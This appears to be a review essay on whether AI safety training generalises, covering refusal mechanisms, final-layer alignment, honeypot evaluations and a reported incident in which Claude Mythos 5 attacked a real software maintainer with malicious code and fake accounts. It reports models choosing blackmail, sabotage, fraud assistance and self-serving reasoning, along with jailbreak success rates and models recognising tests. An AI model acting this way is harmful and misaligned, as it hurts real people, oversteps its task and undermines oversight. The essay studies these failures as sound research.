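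Introducing the verdicts early helped. A model that saw them only after pretraining stopped writing them much sooner when fine-tuned on harmful answers. It also recognised 80% of unsafe responses, compared with 91% for the model that had seen verdicts throughout.

### Inside the network

Safety that depends on a few components may be easy to remove, so researchers have looked for the parts of a network that produce refusals. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models in three ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning on ordinary answers and refusals. The second added written reasoning about why each request was safe or harmful. The third was ORPO, a relative of DPO that learns from pairs of whole responses without a frozen reference model.

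The table shows the resulting behaviour. WildJailbreak contains disguised harmful requests, and StrongREJECT combines direct requests with six kinds of attack.

| Model and training | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
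| Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, supervised | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, supervised | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

The researchers used activation patching on 256 pairs of prompts to find the components responsible for refusal. This method copies a component's activity between runs on the harmful and harmless prompts in each pair and measures how much the tendency to refuse changes. A positive effect means the component supports refusal, and a negative effect means it suppresses refusal.

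In Gemma, both supervised fine-tuning and ORPO spread refusal evenly, with effects between +0.24 and +0.47 across the components tested. But the supervised model gave in to 44.2% of the WildJailbreak prompts, while the ORPO model gave in to 3.4%. Spreading refusal evenly inside a model therefore doesn't guarantee that it carries over to disguised requests. Concentrated refusal can also accompany better resistance to some attacks. In Llama trained with reasoning, a single block in layer 31 had an effect of +0.90, yet the model resisted the StrongREJECT attacks far better than the supervised Llama did. On WildJailbreak, it was about as weak as the supervised Gemma.

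Whether refusal looks distributed across layers also depends on how it is measured. Nguyen and colleagues computed a refusal direction, the average difference in activity between harmful and harmless prompts. With reasoning, its size rose gradually through Llama's layers instead of peaking in the middle, which looks like a distributed mechanism, but patching pointed to a single block. Patching is better evidence of what refusal depends on because it changes the activity and observes the effect.

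Nguyen and colleagues looked for three properties: refusal that doesn't depend on a few components, safety that can be strengthened without damaging other abilities, and behaviour that developers can correct with small local edits. No training method produced all three. In Llama, for example, adding a moderate amount of the refusal direction to the supervised model's activations lowered its score on general-knowledge questions from 35.5% to 16.5%, and doubling the amount lowered it to 0%. Gemma's scores stayed stable under similar steering, but changing a single attention head made its supervised version only slightly safer.

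Part of this trade-off follows from the definitions, because editing a single component can't correct much when no single component has a large effect. Easy correction also has a drawback for a model with public weights, since an attacker can make the same kind of edit. A developer may reasonably give up the third property to get the first.

Some of ORPO's advantage may also come from its training data, because it used a different set of 11,179 prompts, while the two fine-tuned versions learned from 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. The results are also somewhat noisy. When the researchers reran one ORPO model under the same conditions, it changed from refusing to complying on 18 of 256 harmless prompts. They left out reinforcement learning such as GRPO, so we can't tell from the study which internal mechanism a given reward unit produces.

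### Changing only the final layer

Another way to measure internal depth is to ask how much of alignment a very limited change to the network can reproduce. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, allowed changes only to the final layer, which turns the network's summary of the text so far into scores for the next token:

scores = (W + ΔW) × h

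Here h is the base model's summary, W is its original final layer and ΔW is the learned change. The researchers adjusted ΔW until the base model's predictions matched the aligned model's as closely as possible. They call what ΔW captures superficial knowledge, because the layers that relate tokens to each other don't change.

The table gives results for Llama 2, with the 7-billion-parameter model first and the 13-billion-parameter model second.

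| Measure | Base model | Base model with new final layer | Aligned chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to harmful questions | 66%, 80% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| School maths accuracy | 3.7%, 6.6% | 14.0%, 22.6% | 23.0%, 32.4% |
| Truthful and informative answers | 34%, 23% | 66%, 55% | 68%, 71% |

The new final layer reproduced all of the measured safety gain and, on average, 58% of the maths gain and 78% of the truthfulness gain. It matched the aligned model's predictions almost perfectly over about the first 10 tokens and less well later. In one maths problem, it led the base model to set out the costs of some pastries step by step, but the model then added $204, $160 and $330 and got $894. The aligned model got the correct total, $694.

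Refusal is more than a matter of style, because the final layer needs information about harm to refuse harmful questions and answer others. It can get that information only from h, so the base model must already have represented enough about harmfulness for alignment to use. The safety test used plain harmful questions, so it doesn't show whether a new final layer would also reproduce resistance to jailbreaks or good conduct in a long task.

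Chen, Perin and colleagues also attached the same layer to a model whose safety had been removed by fine-tuning, and recovered 88% of the alignment effect without lowering general-knowledge scores. Safety that fails a persistence test may therefore be easy to restore, at least for an operator who controls the model.

### In unfamiliar situations

The most convincing test of whether learned behaviour carries over changes the kind of situation as well as the wording of the request. New harmful questions differ only slightly from the training questions. A bigger change is to train a model in conversation and then test it as an agent that discovers, while reading a company's email, that it could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. Researchers call such tempting scenarios honeypots.

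*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic used these tests on its Claude models. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic honeypots similar to the evaluation, and the model's blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training on scenarios similar to the evaluation also makes the evaluation less able to detect misconduct that remains in other situations.

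The researchers trace the original failures mainly to gaps in training coverage. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all its harmlessness training used chats without tools. The researchers later added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to some of these reinforcement-learning tasks. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for answering them. Models trained on the more varied mixture still improved somewhat faster on the honeypots. The additions changed the text that training started from, which again shows that the choice of prefixes can matter independently of the reward.

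Testing defences separately can also make learned behaviour seem to generalise more than it does. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) found that one jailbreak technique worked on gpt-oss-20b in one of seven categories of harm, while a combination of techniques worked in five. They didn't compare training methods, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the weakness.

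A pass also applies only to the failures the test covers. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues) describes four further kinds of failure in frontier agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers.

Harmful abilities can carry over as well. Li, Tang and colleagues built an artificial world of drugs and effects in which a model was allowed to describe a drug's dangerous effect but not to name a drug that causes a given dangerous effect. They removed every example of forbidden answers from one model's training data. When they supplied the opening of its answer, the model still answered 30.6% of forbidden questions, because it could work backwards from the permitted facts. Removing all mention of dangerous effects nearly eliminated these answers but made the model much worse at answering legitimate questions.

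### Training on reasons

Kutasov and colleagues argue that teaching a model why an action is right generalises better than showing it the right action. They tested this on Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22% of honeypot trials on average, in scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. The researchers then generated new transcripts with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics, and removed the instruction before training. In these transcripts, the assistant discussed its values and obligations as well as taking the right action. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

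A set of conversations in which users asked for advice on their own ethical dilemmas did as well with 3 million tokens as the honeypot set did with 85 million. The model faced no temptation in these conversations and used no tools. The quality of the answers was crucial. Without the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misalignment rate was 19%.

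That last result complicates the explanation, because rewriting could improve the reasons but could also make the answers more consistent, more detailed or better in other ways. The experiments show that some difference in the content of good examples has a large effect, and the reasons are the most likely cause. The developer of the models ran the experiments, and most used supervised fine-tuning, though Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning.

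In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) taught models the reasons for a set of principles separately from examples of following them. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, they trained the models on synthetic documents that discussed the written principles and the motives behind them. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary one-question conversations that followed the principles, and tested them as email agents facing replacement.

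The baseline for comparison used only the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.

| Model | Misalignment before | Baseline with written reasoning | Documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

On Qwen3, the baseline caught up when given enough fine-tuning data, and both methods brought misalignment close to zero. The documents may therefore mainly reduce the number of fine-tuning examples a model needs. Models that had seen the documents also did better than the baseline even when the fine-tuning examples contained no chain of thought. A developer could use this approach to teach principles without training directly on the reasoning that monitors need to read.

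Li, Wichers and colleagues also compared explaining rules with making them more detailed. They started with five rules and either explained the values behind them or added many sub-rules, keeping the two documents the same length. Both changes reduced misalignment. Explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify a harmful action. On Qwen2.5, this happened in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the sub-rules and 2% with the explanations. On Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

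The benefit of training on reasoning was less clear in the refusal study by Nguyen and colleagues. On disguised requests, Llama trained with reasoning did only slightly better than Llama trained on plain answers (45.3% against 47.8%), and ORPO did much better than both. Reasoning did greatly reduce over-refusal in Gemma and Qwen. It may be more useful for telling harmless requests from harmful ones than for handling deliberate disguise.

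The effects of training on principles can also persist through some further training. Kutasov and colleagues prepared several versions of a small Claude model in different ways, then trained them all with reinforcement learning for harmlessness. The versions previously trained on Anthropic's principles kept their advantage. This is an easier test of persistence than fine-tuning on unrelated or harmful data, because the later rewards favoured the same behaviour.

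### The reward unit and carry-over

None of these experiments varies only the size of the scored unit and then measures how safely the model behaves in new situations. Kutasov and colleagues changed the content of the examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues added a stage of training. Li, Tang and colleagues attached labels to passages, but they didn't compare them with labels on whole documents, and the labels were text to imitate rather than rewards.

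The closest result comes from Zhai and colleagues, whose token-level credit also improved accuracy on unfamiliar instruction-following requirements. That result concerns task performance and isn't evidence about honesty or harm, where the model may have an incentive to behave differently when the situation changes.

The claim that reasons matter more than the reward unit is therefore plausible but untested. A direct test would train copies of a model on the same attempts, with the same verdicts and total reward, but vary whether the score is attached to the response, the turn or the passage. Half the copies would first study the reasons behind the rules. The test would then compare all the copies in situations unlike those in training. It would also show whether the two choices interact. For example, a penalty on one passage might carry over to new situations only when the model has learned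 why the passage was wrong.

### Stated judgement and conduct

Asking a model whether an action is wrong tests something different from giving it a reason to take that action. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026 shows how much the results can differ. The institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access, and the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The model was running without the safeguards against cyber misuse that Anthropic uses in its general releases. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempted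 attack caused no real-world harm.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in simulation. When a transcript grows long, a summary replaces its earlier parts to save space. They started from the summary taken just before the model submitted the malicious code, and inserted as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. From each edited summary, they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

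With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples, though with so few samples the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The explicit prohibition changed its behaviour far more than the evidence of harm did.

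Six of the seven models tested, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they answered that doing so would cause real harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question, and when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, it was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack, but this may be partly because it more often recognised that someone was testing its alignment.

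One explanation is that the direct question prompts a model to consider harm in a way the task doesn't. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained any reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Another explanation is motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion allows it to continue. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer was simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. The investigators listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real.

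Asking the question during the task, just before the attack, would help distinguish these explanations. If the model then stopped, it probably hadn't considered the harm before. If it acknowledged the harm and carried on, or found a new excuse, inattention would be a poor explanation.

The incident also limits what we can conclude from the success of training on ethical advice. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model to give users better advice also improved its conduct in honeypots, so judgement in conversation can carry over to action. By May 2026, Anthropic had used these methods in every production model since Opus 4.5. If it also used them for Mythos 5, they didn't close the gap between judgement and action on a long and difficult task. Developers should therefore test a model's advice and its conduct on the same facts, and report how often it acts against its own advice.

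### What behaviour can show about values

Li, Wichers and colleagues use a deliberately trivial example to show why good behaviour doesn't identify the value behind it. They gave two copies of Llama 3.1 8B different documents. One set attributed certain cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other attributed them to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

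Questions about cheese alone could not have revealed this difference. Similarly, a coding assistant that reports failed tests honestly may have learned to be honest, to satisfy a grader that reads the test log, or to write reports in a certain format. All three would produce the same reports during training, so it is worth testing the assistant when no log exists or when the user asks for a summary in another form, where the reports would differ.

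A model's statements about its values are themselves behaviour that needs explaining. Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on Anthropic's principles gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". Neither answer is enough to establish which values guide the model's actions.

Behaviour can still rule out specific explanations. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because its notes lacked evidence that the maintainer was real, adding that evidence should have stopped it. But the experiment can't show that the model believed the evidence while it was working. The model's answers show that it could reach the right conclusion when asked. While working, it may still have ignored the harm, failed to think of it or persuaded itself that the harm wasn't real.

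Good conduct in a test is also weaker evidence when the model recognises the test. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replay because it recognised the simulation too often for them to interpret its behaviour. They still recommend counting misconduct as important evidence when a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Mythos 5 had attacked real people whom it described as simulated.
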